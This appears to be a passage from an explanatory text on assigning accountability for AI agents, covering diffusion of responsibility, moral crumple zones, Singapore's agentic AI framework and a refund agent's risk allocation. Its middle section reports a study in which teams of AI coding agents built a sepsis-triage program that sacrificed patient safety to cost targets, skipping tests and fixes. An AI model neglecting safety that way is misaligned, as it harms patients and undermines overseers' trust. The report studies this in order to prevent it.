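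Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum identified it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits these barriers for systems that learn from data. The other three are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies own their products without being liable for them. California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously is aimed at people who blame the computer, but no law prevents colleagues from blaming each other.

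Sharing responsibility among many people can also make a failure more likely, because people do less about a problem when they think others could deal with it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

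When several people share responsibility for a risk, each may leave it to the others, which can cancel the benefit of having more people. If five employees each have a 50% chance of checking where an agent can send messages, and they decide independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one checks. If each expects the others to do it and their individual chance falls to 10%, the combined chance is only 41%. One person who knows the check is their job, and does it 90% of the time, is far more reliable than that second group.

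People can also misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, a network of ethnographers, quotes her. *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about her work, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

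At the retailer, the nearest operator is the clerk who approves large refunds. If a bad $300 refund goes through, the log will contain the clerk's name, but not the fact that the clerk had 20 requests an hour to check or that the screen didn't show the customer's nine earlier claims. The clerk may still have been careless, but before deciding that, the retailer should ask whether the clerk had the time, information and authority to refuse.

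Like the clerk, an executive can be close to a failure without controlling its causes. This is true of a CISO who answers for every breach but can't stop the agents or pay for safeguards. Naming an owner therefore helps only if that person passes the four tests, and otherwise just decides in advance whom to blame.

### What happened when a team of AI agents got a safety lead

Some recent experimental evidence suggests that naming one responsible party changes what a group does, although the groups tested consisted of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided a programming job among eight coders.

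In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

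Teams sacrificed safety far more often with some models than with others. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Another model's review of the transcripts found that Mythos Preview teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it if they did notice. Across all five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. The coders tended to keep to their own part of the program, which was sensible for each of them but meant that nobody was checking that the whole program kept patients safe.

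The researchers then tried several remedies. In one, the manager made a single coder responsible for the whole system's safety and let it change any file. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification, the gain rose to about 32 points. This combination was the only remedy that worked reliably with every model on this task.

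Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager or having them review each other's work. A group chat helped some models, but only partly.

The results were less clear on two other tasks. When agents built a news recommender, the gap between teams and single agents was 3 to 17 points. The lead and the document together closed most of that gap for four of the five models, but the three behaviours explained much less of the difference. When agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought one older model's teams above the level of a single agent.

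This evidence is only suggestive for people. Developers train AI models to follow instructions closely, so an agent told it is responsible for safety will probably act accordingly. A human safety lead may also worry about a bonus, a friendship or the next promotion. The agent could change any file without asking, which few human safety leads can do. It also didn't face resentment from colleagues or have to stay attentive for years. All the models were Anthropic's, and two of the four researchers work there.

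The safety score also ignored cost, and teams that caught more sepsis cases generally spent more on treatment. The experiment therefore shows that a safety lead changes a group's priorities, but the retailer still has to decide how much caution it wants. The combination of a named lead and the power to change things carries over best, and it is close to the definition of a risk owner.

The study applies more directly to the retailer's own agents. If the photo-inspection, refund and chat agents work together, the retailer could assign one agent to check the final result and give it the power to hold a payment. A person should still own the risk, because an agent can't be held accountable for the result.

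### The duties in Singapore's framework

Few public documents describe who should do what in as much detail as Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the government updated the framework on 20 May with case studies and new practices. The current version draws on comments from more than 60 companies.

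The framework divides duties among four groups, an example that organisations can adapt. Key decision makers, from board members to department heads, set goals, decide which uses to permit and what data agents may access, and establish how staff escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams define basic security controls, provide secure-by-default templates and regularly attack the agents to find weaknesses. Users have to complete training, follow the rules and report faults promptly.

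This fits the three lines model fairly well, though it has no equivalent of internal audit. More importantly, none of the four lists names anyone to accept the remaining risk. Elsewhere, IMDA leaves it to "organisations" to decide whether that risk is tolerable. Since the first group runs from the board to department heads, a company could follow the list and still have several people who each believe someone else has accepted the risk.

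In one of the framework's case studies, the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the agents serve a real business need, and stays accountable for their responsible use and for human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, the AI Factory team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. The owner therefore comes from the business, and the people who advise on risk are separate from those who build the system. This is an easy test of the arrangement, because a person reads everything the agents write before it has any effect.

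Two of the framework's other recommendations affect ownership. An employee shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves, and the company should record all the permissions employees delegate. If the people who supervise an agent are unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

### An allocation for the refund agent

At the retailer, the head of customer service owns the refund agent's risk and answers for any losses it causes, within a limit the board sets.

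| Decision | Who makes it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable loss from one failure | Board, on the finance director's advice | $15,000, reviewed every year |
| Cap per refund | Head of customer service | Up to $300 |
| Temporary cap above $300 | Finance director, after hearing from the CISO | Two weeks at most, then ends automatically |
| Permanent cap above $300 | Board, by raising the acceptable loss | Needs evidence from the lower cap |
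| Stopping the agent | Duty manager or security desk | On suspicion, without asking anyone |
| Restarting it | Head of customer service | Staff have found the cause and the CISO has no objection |
| Reporting to the board | Head of customer service | Every quarter, with separate comments from the CISO |

The $300 comes from the formula for the largest loss, rearranged:

**highest cap = acceptable loss ÷ (refunds per minute × minutes until stopped)**

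If the board limits the total loss to $15,000, each refund can be as large as $300, because the agent can issue only 10 refunds a minute and stops automatically after 5 minutes. The board makes one decision in terms it understands, and customer service makes the detailed ones. The cap is $100 per refund today, so the head of customer service can raise it to as much as $300 as evidence comes in, without going back to the board.

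Raising the rate limit can also lower the highest cap the calculation allows, which people might overlook. When the second country opens, the retailer will probably need to double the rate limit to 20 a minute. The highest cap then falls to $150 unless the engineers can make the automatic stop work in half the time. Changing the rate limit should therefore require the same approval as changing the cap.

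The payments team enters the caps in the payment system, and it shouldn't report to the head of customer service. Before raising a cap, the team checks that the right person has approved the change, but it doesn't judge whether the change is wise. This check stops a manager under pressure during a sale from raising the cap alone. The error budget can settle most ordinary arguments about when to release a new version.

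At night, the automatic stop acts first. If it misses something, the duty manager or the security desk has to decide quickly with little information, so the retailer should make stopping the agent the easy choice. Suppose 200 refund requests arrive between midnight and 8 a.m. If the duty manager stops the agent at midnight over a false alarm, five clerks can clear the backlog in two hours. If the manager waits until morning and the alarm is real, the agent could spend its full daily budget of $100,000. The retailer should promise in writing that nobody will be punished for a false alarm.

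A smaller retailer with nobody on duty at night could set a lower budget for those hours. The 200 requests come to about $8,000, so a night budget of $10,000 would not affect honest customers and would limit the loss from a runaway agent to $10,000. Refunds above the cap would wait until a clerk arrives, as the Singapore framework recommends.

The quarterly report should fit on a page. It should list the agent's losses, its current worst case in dollars, how often staff stopped it and why, which exceptions are in force, and how many of the fake bad requests the clerks refused. The CISO's comments should go to the board unedited. Internal audit should take its own sample from the payment records every year and report directly to the board, since the head of customer service has an interest in the figures looking good.

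Customer service can't manage every risk. The CIO should own the risk of a supplier outage that stops several agents at once, because no single unit can decide how much spare capacity the company needs. The refund agent's owner should also own any harm the photo agent's reports cause to refunds, even if another team runs the photo agent, because only customer service can decide how far to rely on those reports.

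An agent can also easily stay in use after its owner changes jobs, so the register of approved agents should name both the owner and a deputy. If both have left, the platform should stop renewing the agent's credentials until someone else accepts the risk. Someone will probably do so after a day of handling the agent's work, such as refunds, by hand.
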